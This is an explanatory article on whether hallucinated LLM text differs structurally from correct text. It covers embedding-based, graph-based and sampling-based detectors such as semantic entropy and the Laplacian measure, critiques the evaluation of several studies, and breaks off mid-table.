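# Structural differences between hallucinated and correct text, and detectors built on embeddings and semantic graphs

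## What does it mean for hallucinated content to differ in structure?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, which is a word or part of a word. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source the model should have used. Errors by older language models were often easy to spot because the output was nonsense. Alansari and Luqman (2025) observe in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that the output of modern models reads well whether or not it is true.

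Several research groups have reported that hallucinated text differs from correct text in structure. They look for the difference in the distances between numerical representations of texts, in graphs that link similar statements or extracted facts, and in graphs of the model's own computation. Researchers want detectors based on these differences because checking an answer against outside knowledge is only as reliable as that knowledge. Alansari and Luqman's survey describes retrieval-based checking as extremely sensitive to the quality of that knowledge. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also seek a detector that works on new questions to which humans may not know the answer.

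### Factual errors and unsupported claims

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to statements that the source document does not support, even true ones. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, it also came to cover false statements about the world.

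A factual error is a hallucination judged against facts about the world. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse. An unsupported claim is instead judged against a supplied source. In another of their examples, an article reports that the invented company TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary says that TechCorp exceeded expectations, a mistake a reader can detect from the article alone.

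Judgments of whether an answer is true and whether its source supports it can differ, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) stress in *Mycelium*, a comparison of detectors and the datasets that test them. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a supplied document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. When a user asks where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but unsupported by the document. Mars would have been false but supported, so a detector that compares answers with documents should flag Paris and accept Mars.

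Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Suppose a source names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and the model adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. Nothing in the source supports or contradicts the date. Alansari and Luqman call such an addition an "extrinsic" hallucination, and one that contradicts the source "intrinsic". Liu and colleagues' formal definition covers only claims that are false according to the chosen reference, so it excludes claims of unknown status. Bang and colleagues depart further from common usage and define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, they consider the answer outdated but not hallucinated. The broader definition treats the Tokyo answer like any other factual error.

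In this last disagreement, a model that learned the Tokyo answer from accurate text produces it the same way it produces a correct answer. There is no obvious reason for the wording, or the computation behind it, to change when the next Games open and the answer becomes outdated.

### Embeddings and graphs

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The encoder is usually a different model from the one that wrote the text. BERT, an encoder that several hallucination detectors use, produces 768 numbers for each text.

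The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Embeddings that point the same way have similarity 1, and those at right angles have similarity 0.

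Take three sentences: (A) "A cat is asleep on the sofa." (B) "A kitten naps on the couch." (C) "The sofa cost 400 euros." An encoder might give them these similarities, which are invented:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.88 | 1 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.41 | 1 |

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Here each sentence is a node, and an edge joins two sentences when their similarity reaches a chosen threshold. The edge can carry the similarity as its weight. With a threshold of 0.85, the only edge is between A and B, and lowering the threshold to 0.4 adds the other two edges. The sentences are the same in both cases, so part of the graph's structure comes from the choice of threshold. Published detectors have used both values, with different encoders. Nothing in the table depends on whether the sofa really cost 400 euros.

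The nodes of a semantic graph may be statements, single facts, or several answers to the same question, and the edges may represent stated relations rather than similarity.

### Four claims under one name

"Structural difference" covers at least four claims. They concern different objects, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The boldest claim is that hallucinated statements resemble one another whatever the question. If so, a false statement about a drug and a false statement about a football club share some feature of their embeddings that true statements lack, and a detector trained on labelled statements can recognise hallucinations on subjects absent from its training data. Such a detector needs only text and the labelled examples. Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues (2024) built one on this hypothesis in *Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in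 Large Language Models*. In *Hallucination Detection*, Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025) compared the distances among hallucinated answers to many questions with the distances among correct ones.

Farquhar and colleagues compared a model's repeated answers to the same question. Asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, although the instructions were identical. They claim that wrong answers vary in meaning more than correct ones, so ten samples from a model that lacks the answer will contain more distinct meanings than ten from a model that has it. Detection therefore requires sampling the model repeatedly, which is often enough on its own. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, classes these sample-consistency methods as "black-box" because they need only the text a model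 returns, not access to its internal states, so they suit commercial models.

False answers can scatter within one question while false statements cluster across questions, because the comparisons are different. But scatter doesn't reveal a common misconception that a model has learned, since the model will repeat it every time. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this case as "confidently wrong". Belikova and Rykov accordingly call consistency "only an indirect proxy for factual support".

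Another idea is that the parts of a hallucinated answer connect poorly, either to each other or to the source. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests this on systems that fetch passages from a document collection before answering. The method builds a graph whose nodes are the question, each passage, and each answer sentence longer than ten tokens. An edge connects a passage to the question, an answer sentence, or another passage if their cosine similarity is at least 0.4. The prediction is that hallucinated answers have fewer or weaker links to the evidence.

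*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson et al., 2024) instead turns the answer into a knowledge graph, a set of triples such as (TechCorp, exceeded, analyst expectations). It then checks each triple against the source with an entailment model, which classifies whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The TechCorp summary shares most of its vocabulary with the article it contradicts, so a similarity edge would probably join the two, while an entailment model might detect the contradiction. Both methods need the source as well as the answer. Checking the answer's claims against each other doesn't require the source, but it can't detect an answer that is internally consistent but false.

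The remaining claim concerns the model's internal computation rather than the finished text. As a model processes a text, components called attention heads assign weights that determine how much each token's computation draws on other tokens. Each head's weights form a graph, with tokens as nodes and weights as edges. The claim is that these graphs have a different shape when the model hallucinates. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) computes a number from the shape of each graph and uses two small labelled sets, one hallucinated and one grounded in the source, to find the heads that separate them best. It scores a new answer by averaging this number over those heads. The method requires access to the model's internals, which open models allow and most commercial services do not.

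Some of these detectors work around the restriction by running the text through a second, open model. The model that wrote the text is the writer model, and the one whose internals the detector uses is the reader model. Belikova and Rykov warn that this replaces the original signal with a different one. It also changes the claim from one about what happens inside a model when it makes an error to one about how another model processes false text.

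### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each item a score, higher for items more likely to be hallucinated. The item may be a whole answer, a sentence or a single claim, and results for one unit do not carry over to another. Suppose a detector scores ten answers, three of them hallucinated:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
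| Hallucinated | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

With a threshold of 0.65 the detector flags answers 1 to 4.

- Coverage, also known as recall, is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags: 2 of 3, or 67%.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags: 2 of 7, or 29%.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that it labels rightly: 2 hallucinated and 5 correct ones out of 10, or 70%.

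A detector that never flagged anything would also reach 70% accuracy, because seven of the ten answers are correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 raises coverage to 100% and the false positive rate to 43%, but accuracy stays at 70%. Readers can therefore learn little from accuracy alone unless they know what share of the items are hallucinated.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. The ten answers give 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. Answers 2 and 3 each outscore six correct answers and answer 6 outscores four, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

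AUC-PR, the area under the precision–recall curve, puts more weight on the top of the ranking. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. As the threshold falls to each hallucinated answer in turn, precision is 1/2 at answer 2, 2/3 at answer 3 and 3/6 at answer 6. Averaging the three, a common way to compute the area, gives 0.56. The chance level for AUC-PR is roughly the share of hallucinated items, 0.3 in this example, rather than a fixed 0.5. Nonkes and colleagues list 0.73 for random scoring on a collection where most sentences are inaccurate.

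### Group differences and individual answers

Many studies that report structural differences measure some quantity in hallucinated and correct texts, then compute a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the two groups were alike. A tiny p-value is good evidence that a difference exists, but it doesn't measure how much the groups overlap. Ricco and colleagues obtained p-values below 0.01 on about 524,000 distances in each group, yet their best detector labelled 66% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

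Suppose two bell-shaped groups have the same spread, and let *d* be the difference between their averages divided by their standard deviation. With *n* independent measurements in each group, the test statistic is about *d*√(*n*/2), so it grows without limit as data accumulate. With 524,000 measurements per group, a difference of *d* = 0.01 yields a statistic of about 5 and a p-value below one in a million. For groups of equal size, the best possible threshold has an accuracy of Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This accuracy does not depend on *n*, and for *d* = 0.01 it is 50.2%.

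| *d* | Best accuracy, Φ(*d*/2) | AUROC, Φ(*d*/√2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 1.66 | 80% | 0.88 |
| 2.7 | 91% | 0.97 |

Researchers in other fields encountered this problem earlier. In psychiatry, Loth, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery*, simulated patients and controls and found that at *d* = 1, conventionally a large effect, 48% of patients still fell within one standard deviation of the control average. A test that correctly identifies 80% of patients and 80% of controls requires *d* = 1.66. *Combining complex networks and data mining* (2016), which covers graph measures, includes a simulation where the p-value was near 10⁻³⁰ but the classification error was still around 40%. Accuracy can also be statistically significant but too low to be useful. *Unconscious lie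 detection as an example of a widespread fallacy* (2014) gives the example of 51% accuracy, which could be distinguished from chance with enough data.

A detector can still be useful when the average difference is small. Loth and colleagues point out that when one group is skewed, most of its members can overlap with the other group while a minority lies well outside it. Hallucinations in such a minority would be easy to flag with few false positives, though coverage would be low. Checking for such a minority requires each item's score, or coverage at a stated false positive rate, because averages and p-values don't show it.

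## Do hallucinated statements resemble one another?

The two studies that compared hallucinated statements across questions both reported that they differ from correct ones, but in different ways. Nonkes and colleagues expected false statements to lie close together. A year later, Ricco and colleagues found that the hallucinated answers they analysed tended to lie further apart than the correct ones.

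### A graph of biomedical statements

The idea grew out of *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), a detector that compares a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. Nonkes and colleagues asked whether similarity between answers to different questions is also informative. They drew on homophily, the tendency of similar things to be connected. If falsehood is a characteristic of a text, as its topic is, then false statements should have other false statements as neighbours.

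They took 2,000 biomedical questions from MS MARCO, a collection of questions with human-written answers, and used only questions whose answer had at least five words. They then told a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters to imagine that it was writing a multiple-choice exam. Each prompt asked for one correct answer followed by four misleading ones. They ran the prompt once with the question alone and once with a background passage, which gave eleven statements per question:

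- the human-written answer (label 3)
- a correct answer that Llama 2 wrote with the passage (label 2)
- a correct answer that Llama 2 wrote without the passage (label 1)
- eight false answers that Llama 2 wrote on request (label 0)

BERT turned each of the 22,000 statements into an embedding. An edge joined two statements if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.85, a threshold the researchers chose by trial and error to keep the graph reasonably connected. About 26 million of the 240 million possible pairs exceeded it. A statement therefore had about 2,400 neighbours on average, at most ten of which could be answers to the same question.

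A graph attention network classifies each node of a graph partly by its neighbours. In outline, this one worked as follows:

1. A small network compressed each statement's embedding from 768 numbers to 32. Call the result **h**ᵢ for statement *i*.
2. For each neighbour *j*, the attention layer computed a relevance score *e*ᵢⱼ from the two compressed embeddings and the similarity on the edge.
3. The layer turned the scores into weights that sum to 1: αᵢⱼ = exp(*e*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ᵢₖ). Three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would receive weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
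4. The layer added up the neighbours' embeddings in those proportions, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ **W** **h**ⱼ, where **W** is a matrix that the network learns. Two such calculations ran side by side, and together they gave three output numbers for the statement.

The three outputs stand for "label 1 or higher", "label 2 or higher" and "label 3". Mistaking a false statement for a human-written answer therefore counts as three errors, and mistaking it for a label 1 answer counts as one. For each statement, the network receives the neighbouring statements' embeddings but not their labels. The researchers cut every edge to a test statement during training and restored these edges for the final test.

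BERT's embeddings alone did not separate the labels well enough. The researchers had expected this, since BERT learns to represent meaning and grammar rather than truth. They therefore added contrastive learning, which uses labelled examples to train another network to move embeddings with the same label closer together and those with different labels further apart. This step creates some of the structure the study was looking for, at least among the training statements, so the researchers can only test whether that structure was already there by using held-out statements.

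The main measure was macro-recall: the share of statements recognised for each label, averaged over the four labels. Guessing gives 0.25.

| Classifier | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Five nearest neighbours, majority vote | 0.243 | – |
| Plain network, answer only | 0.226 | – |
| DeBERTa (a larger language model), question and answer | 0.321 | – |
| Plain network, contrastive learning | 0.359 | 0.373 |
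| Graph attention | 0.497 | 0.483 |
| Graph attention, contrastive learning | 0.531 | 0.514 |

The best model's test AUC-PR was 0.406, compared with a chance level of about 0.25 if the score averages the four labels equally. Contrastive learning raised macro-recall from 0.51 to 0.82 on the training statements but by only three points on the test set, so most of the separation it produced did not generalize to new statements.

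The nearest-neighbour result is the most direct test of whether statements lie near others of their own kind. It is no better than chance, even though the researchers ran it on the embeddings from contrastive learning. Its macro-recall is 0.24 and its macro-precision is 0.19, close to the 0.25 and 0.18 that a classifier would score by labelling every statement hallucinated. A majority vote is an insensitive test when 73% of the statements are false, because a true statement needs an unusual set of neighbours to be labelled true. Still, the result does not suggest that false and true statements form visible clusters.

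The graph network did much better than the plain network, so the neighbours supplied some information. Nonkes and colleagues take this as evidence that hallucinations share characteristics which a graph can reveal. They did not publish the average similarity between pairs of false statements or between false and true ones. Comparing these averages would have tested the hypothesis without a classifier.

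### What the network may have learned

Llama 2 deliberately wrote the false statements in this dataset, after first writing the correct answer. The prompt asked for "plausible distractors" but also told the model to ensure that they were "not easily mistaken for accurate information". Nonkes and colleagues assumed that inducing the errors would have little effect on the results. That assumption seems doubtful, because four distractors written in a row under the same instruction may well share phrasing. A spontaneous error comes from an attempt to answer correctly, so it has no obvious reason to read differently from a correct answer.

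Another possible cue is that people wrote the label 3 answers and Llama 2 wrote everything else. A classifier that could tell human from machine text perfectly, but had no information about truth, could give label 3 to the human answers and label 0 to the rest. Its recall would be 100% for two labels and zero for the other two, a macro-recall of 0.50, almost matching the best model. Its macro-precision would be 0.45, below the reported 0.54, so the network did not do exactly this. But the published tables give only averages over the four labels, so they can't be used to work out how much of the score came from recognising human prose.

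The data split is also a problem. The researchers assigned individual statements at random, 70% to training and 15% each to validation and testing, rather than keeping all the statements on one question together. For each test statement, an average of seven of the ten other statements on the same question were therefore in the training set. The three correct answers to a question are probably close paraphrases, so a network that has learned to label one of them as correct could recognise another by its content, without having learned anything about truth in general. To show that hallucinations share characteristics "independent of the query", the researchers would have needed to test on questions absent from training.

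Nonkes and colleagues said they were not trying to match the best detectors, and they listed several limits of their method. Building the ordered labels and the graph takes effort, the network's decisions come without explanations, and each new statement has to be compared with all the existing ones, which rules out real-time use. They also chose not to test on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, because its answers are true or false only in combination with their questions. This is also true of many answers in ordinary use. For example, "In 1969" is correct for one question and wrong for another, and a method that embeds only the answer can't distinguish the two cases.

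### Claims written by people

The researchers then applied their method to FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims that people wrote by paraphrasing facts from Wikipedia and altering them. Each claim is labelled supported, refuted or not enough information. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition on this data. The winning system searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled 68.2% of the claims correctly. The graph network came close, at 64.7%, without any evidence, which suggests that false claims have something in common.

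They do, and Schuster, Shah and colleagues had already identified the resemblance in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019). They trained BERT to classify FEVER claims from the claim alone and obtained 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a similar 61.5% for the related model RoBERTa, and 79.1% when only supported and refuted claims are included. The graph network's 64.7% is thus about three points higher than a standard classifier's result without a graph. Even this gap is uncertain, because the test labels were hidden and Schuster and colleagues used FEVER's development set instead.

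The explanation lies in how people write false claims. Annotators often falsified a true statement by negating it, so certain phrases reveal the label:

| Phrase | Refuted, training set | Refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 83% | 90% |
| "yet to" | 90% | 96% |
| "failed to" | 88% | 96% |

Only about 20% of all training claims are labeled "refuted". Schuster and colleagues also tested whether the classifier was using world knowledge stored in its word embeddings. They trained an older type of sentence classifier once with ordinary word embeddings and once with random ones, which contain no such knowledge. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1% with the random embeddings, so most of the margin over guessing came from patterns within the dataset.

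They then built a test set in which a claim's wording gives no clue to whether the evidence supports it. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state a contrary fact. For example, one original claim says that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and its counterpart says that he moved to California at 15. Each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so any method that sees only the claim, including the graph network, must score 50%. Systems that use evidence had also relied heavily on cues in the claim. On the new pairs, the competition's winning system dropped from 81.8% to 58.7%, and BERT with evidence dropped from 86.2% to 58.3%.

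FEVER therefore contains false statements that resemble one another across subjects, but the resemblance comes from the annotators' habits. Language models wrote none of the claims, so the resemblance is not evidence about them.

Nonkes and colleagues also reported a higher precision than the winning system, 0.471 against 0.423, but these numbers measure different things. The winning system's figure, which Thorne and colleagues published as 42.27%, is the share of its retrieved sentences that were valid evidence. The method Nonkes and colleagues used retrieves no evidence, so it has no equivalent figure.

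### Errors that a model made unprompted

The remaining test used sentences that a model had got wrong without instructions to do so. For *SelfCheckGPT*, researchers asked GPT-3 to write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people, and had annotators judge each of the 1,908 sentences. They rated 39.9% as majorly inaccurate, 33.1% as having minor inaccuracies and 27.0% as accurate. Of the datasets in the study, this is the closest to ordinary hallucination. The scores are AUC-PR:

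| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.730 | 0.270 |
| Graph attention with contrastive learning | 0.780 | 0.400 |
| SelfCheckGPT, weakest variant by these measures | 0.820 | 0.442 |
| SelfCheckGPT, best variant | 0.934 | 0.671 |

The graph network beat guessing by 5 points on inaccurate sentences and 13 on accurate ones. Nonkes and colleagues compared it only with the SelfCheckGPT variant that measures sentence similarity with BERTScore. That variant came last or nearly last of the five in most comparisons, and last on both measures shown here. The best variant asks a language model whether each of 20 further samples supports the sentence. *FactSelfCheck* (2025), which compares individual facts rather than whole sentences, later reached 0.925 on inaccurate sentences from the same collection. Repeated samples are evidently far more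 informative here than a sentence's position among unrelated sentences. Nonkes and colleagues suggest that their network had too few training examples, which is plausible because it trained on only part of the 1,908 sentences.

Even the small gain over guessing may come partly from how the data was split. In 32 of the 238 passages, every sentence is majorly inaccurate because GPT-3 invented the whole biography. Those passages contain 276 sentences, about a fifth of all the inaccurate ones. The researchers split the data at random, apparently by sentence again, which would put sentences about the same person in both the training set and the test set. A classifier could then learn that sentences about a particular person are false and label the rest of the passage correctly. To rule this out, the researchers would have to keep all the sentences from a passage in the same set.

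### Distances among the answers of two models

To collect hallucinations without asking a model to write false statements, Ricco and colleagues used questions that the model could not know the answer to. GPT-4 wrote 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023. The researchers labelled the answers by each model's training cutoff, without checking them. They labelled all of Llama 2's answers as hallucinated because its training data ended in September 2022, and all of Llama 3's as correct because its data ran to December 2023.

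For each question, they sampled up to 16 training answers per model and held back up to four more for testing. They removed punctuation and common words and used a program called KeyBERT to extract the *n* most important keywords from each answer, with *n* from 1 to 10. BERT then turned each set of keywords into a single embedding. The method therefore compares small sets of words cut to their stems, such as "economi, pandem, trend, tariff, macroeconom", rather than statements that could be true or false.

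The researchers measured how far apart the embeddings lay with the Minkowski distance:

*d*(**x**, **y**) = (Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

This is the ordinary straight-line distance when *p* = 2, and the sum of the differences along each axis when *p* = 1. Between the points (0, 0) and (3, 4), the distance is 5 for *p* = 2, 7 for *p* = 1 and about 13.9 for *p* = 0.5. They tried all three values because small exponents can behave better in spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

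The researchers computed the distance between every pair of answers from each model, pooling all 64 questions. They then compared the two sets of distances using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)), which is zero when two distributions *P* and *Q* are identical. The divergence reached 0.138 with 16 answers per question. The difference was clearest in the upper quarter of the distances, where the hallucinated answers were more spread out.

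For two bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, the KL divergence is *d*²/2, with *d* as defined earlier. A divergence of 0.138 then corresponds to *d* ≈ 0.53, which allows an accuracy of at most about 60% when classifying from a single distance. The study's distributions do not fit this form exactly, so the conversion is rough, but it shows that they overlap heavily. The highest divergence in the study was 0.254, with four answers per question and nine keywords.

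To classify a new answer, the researchers first fitted a smooth curve to each collection of distances by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every observed distance and averages the bumps. They then measured the new answer's distance to every hallucinated training answer, found the height of the curve for hallucinated answers at each distance, and added up the logarithms of those heights. They did the same with the correct training answers and their curve, and gave the new answer the label with the larger total.

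This rule should favour the label "correct". It compares two sets of distances, each on its own curve, and a typical answer scores higher on a narrow curve because a narrow curve is taller than a wide one. The curve for correct answers is narrower because those answers lie closer together. Ricco and colleagues did find that their detector was better at recognising correct answers than hallucinated ones.

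### Author and correctness

In this experiment, Llama 2 wrote every hallucinated answer and Llama 3 wrote every correct one, so the design can't show whether a difference between the groups reflects correctness or something else about how the two models write. Ricco and colleagues started by assuming that answers from one model lie closer together than answers from different models, and they reported that their results confirmed this effect of authorship.

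The study lacks a simple control, asking both models about events before September 2022, which both could know about. If Llama 2's answers were still more spread out, the difference would come from the model itself. Comparing right and wrong answers from the same model would be a better control, but the study doesn't do this either.

The sample answers in its appendix suggest that the detector was picking up off-topic text. Asked how the global economy performed between September 2022 and September 2023, Llama 2 produced a homework assignment about the use of technology in learning. Another answer was a string of motivational quotations, from Mark Twain to Will Smith. Neither is a hallucination in the usual sense, since neither makes a claim about the economy. The output is probably explained by the researchers' choice of models, since they link to the base versions of both, which continue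 a text rather than answer a question.

The answers labelled correct are not reliable either. One describes a tariff agreement that President Trump reached by telephone, although he was not in office at the time. Another attributes the world's growth to "major economies" and then lists dozens of countries and territories, including Haiti and the Cayman Islands. One of the questions also asks about agreements reached during the period at the COP28 climate conference, which opened two months after the period ended. The detector may therefore have been separating text that stays on the subject from text that doesn't.

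The Wilcoxon test has a separate weakness because it treats the distances as independent. Each group's 523,776 distances come from only 1,024 answers, so every answer contributes to 1,023 distances, and one odd answer shifts them all. If two distances that share an answer have correlation ρ, the variance of the average distance among *m* answers is 1 + 2(*m* − 2)ρ times what it would be for independent distances. With *m* = 1,024 and ρ = 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration, the factor is about 103, so the true margin of error is about ten times the apparent one. The correction would have to be larger still because 16 answers share each question. A difference as large as the KL divergences suggest might still be significant after correction, but the reported p-values below 0.01 are unreliable, and no p-value could show whether correctness or authorship caused the difference.

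### The 66% accuracy

The reported accuracy of 66% is the best result from 210 settings, which combined seven numbers of answers per question, ten numbers of keywords and three values of *p*. Ricco and colleagues compared the settings on the same test data they used to report this result, so chance probably inflated it. The average accuracy over all 210 settings is 54%. For *p* = 0.5, the value that gave the best result, the average is 50.5%, and 35 of the 70 settings did worse than guessing.

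The best setting had two test answers per question from each model, 256 in all. If these were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 66% accuracy would be about 6 points either way. The real margin is wider because several answers share each question. The test also used the same 64 questions as training, so the result doesn't measure accuracy on new questions.

The data contain some signal. With a single keyword, accuracy was between 58% and 66% in all 21 settings, which is too consistent to be explained by a lucky choice of setting. However, the settings share much of their data, so they are not 21 separate confirmations. One plausible reason for the signal is that on-topic answers to the same question often yield the same keyword, which makes the distance between them zero, while off-topic answers yield unrelated words.

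The best setting also had an F1 score of 0.65, where F1 is a kind of average of precision and coverage. Since the two groups were equal in size, these figures imply a coverage of about 63% and a false positive rate of about 31%. A larger difference between the distributions did not mean better detection, as the setting with the highest KL divergence, 0.254, had an accuracy of 52%.

Ricco and colleagues ranked their method second among eleven, behind only HaloScope, a detector that trains a classifier on a model's hidden states. The ranking has little meaning because their table compares different measures on different data. They presented the other ten figures as accuracies, but these are AUROC values from *HaloScope* (2024), measured on Llama 2's answers to TruthfulQA. The difference in measure doesn't by itself favor the new method, because an accuracy of 66% corresponds to an AUROC of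 about 0.72 in the bell-curve model. The difference in data matters more. TruthfulQA's questions lead models to repeat popular errors, and several detectors that do badly on it do much better elsewhere. For example, lexical similarity, which compares the wording of repeated answers, has an AUROC of 0.56 on TruthfulQA and 0.76 on TriviaQA.

The researchers called their results preliminary. They acknowledged that some Llama 3 answers might be hallucinated, that both models were small, and that the number of distances grows with the square of the number of answers. They suggested that future work use existing datasets with labelled hallucinations, which would address the confound only if the same model had written both the correct and the hallucinated texts.

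### Traits of style

If hallucinated texts share a trait across subjects, it may be style. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) analysed outputs from popular hallucination benchmarks and found that the hallucinated ones read more like stories (had more "narrativity") and were more semantically coherent than the truthful ones. They compare this with the human habit of using stories to make sense of things, and argue that hallucinations may therefore have some value.

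The finding conflicts with the idea that hallucinated answers lack coherence. As in the two embedding studies, however, the texts come from benchmarks. If a benchmark's makers obtained false and true texts in different ways, the procedure could have produced the difference in narrativity, as it produced the negations in FEVER. The study dates from 2024 and describes the models behind the benchmarks of that time, so newer models may write differently when they are wrong.

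Much of the geometric work since then has studied other objects. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes methods that compare batches of responses sampled from a model, track hidden states across layers, or look for clusters among single-token embeddings.

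## Do wrong answers to one question scatter more than right ones?

A factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that knows the answer should repeat it when asked several times, while a model that is guessing should give different answers. If a model gives answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, two samples agree with probability Σ *p*ᵢ². At least 81% of pairs agree when the model gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 5% when it guesses evenly among 20 answers.

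This comparison keeps the model and the question fixed, so differences of author or subject can't explain the result, as they could in the experiments on unrelated questions. But the reasoning doesn't apply to every question. Guesses at a yes-or-no question agree half the time, because there is only one wrong answer. Other questions have more than one right answer. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives the example of when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so both years are defensible, and a model that alternates between them is not hallucinating.

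### Semantic entropy

Two samples can express the same answer in different words, so a detector has to compare meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy for this purpose in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in the 2024 paper that includes the Sotorasib example. The method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Use an entailment model to compare them, and group answers that imply each other in both directions.
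3. Add up the probabilities that the language model assigned to the answers in each group *c*, which gives *p*(*c*).
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*).

A variant for commercial models that don't reveal probabilities uses each group's share of the samples instead.

In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model names the city whose patron god was Zeus. "Olympia" and "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" fall into one group and "Corinth" into another. Suppose that three of five samples mean Olympia and two mean Corinth. The entropy is then −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Five matching answers would give 0, and five different ones would give ln 5, or about 1.61.

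The grouping is all or nothing, which is a weakness when answers such as "Greece" and "Olympia" are neither the same nor entirely different. The entailment model may also match A with B and B with C but not A with C, in which case the groups depend on the order of the comparisons.

### Graphs of sampled answers

Lin and colleagues avoided the grouping step by treating each answer as a node and keeping the degree of similarity as the weight of the edge. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the entailment model's probability that one answer implies the other, averaged over the two directions. Let **W** be the table of these weights and **D** a diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of **W**, known as the degrees of the nodes. The graph's normalized Laplacian is

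**L** = **I** − **D**^(−1/2) **W** **D**^(−1/2)

where **I** is the identity matrix. The number of eigenvalues of **L** that equal zero is the number of disconnected parts of the graph. Lin and colleagues used this fact to build a continuous count of meanings from the eigenvalues λₖ:

*U* = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

If the Olympia answers have no similarity to the Corinth answers, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so *U* = 2. If every Olympia answer has similarity *s* to every Corinth answer, *U* = 3/(3 + 2*s*) + 2/(2 + 3*s*). *U* falls as *s* rises, and reaches 1 when all five answers are equivalent.

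They also tested a simpler measure, the average distance between answers, where distance is one minus similarity. For *m* answers it equals the trace of (*m***I** − **D**) divided by *m*², which is 0.48(1 − *s*) in the example. Unlike the eigenvalue measure, the degrees also give each answer its own confidence score. When *s* = 0, each Olympia answer scores 3/5 and each Corinth answer 2/5. A system could use these scores to choose which answer to return.

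Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues introduced kernel language entropy in 2024. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the von Neumann entropy of a kernel, a similarity matrix derived from the semantic graph. If the kernel's eigenvalues μₖ are scaled to sum to 1, this entropy is −Σ μₖ ln μₖ. The simplest kernel for the five answers is **W**/5, which has two non-zero eigenvalues, (5 ± √(1 + 24*s*²))/10. When *s* = 0, these are 0.6 and 0.4, so the kernel language entropy equals the semantic entropy.

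| Similarity *s* between the groups | Semantic entropy | Laplacian measure | Average distance | Von Neumann entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
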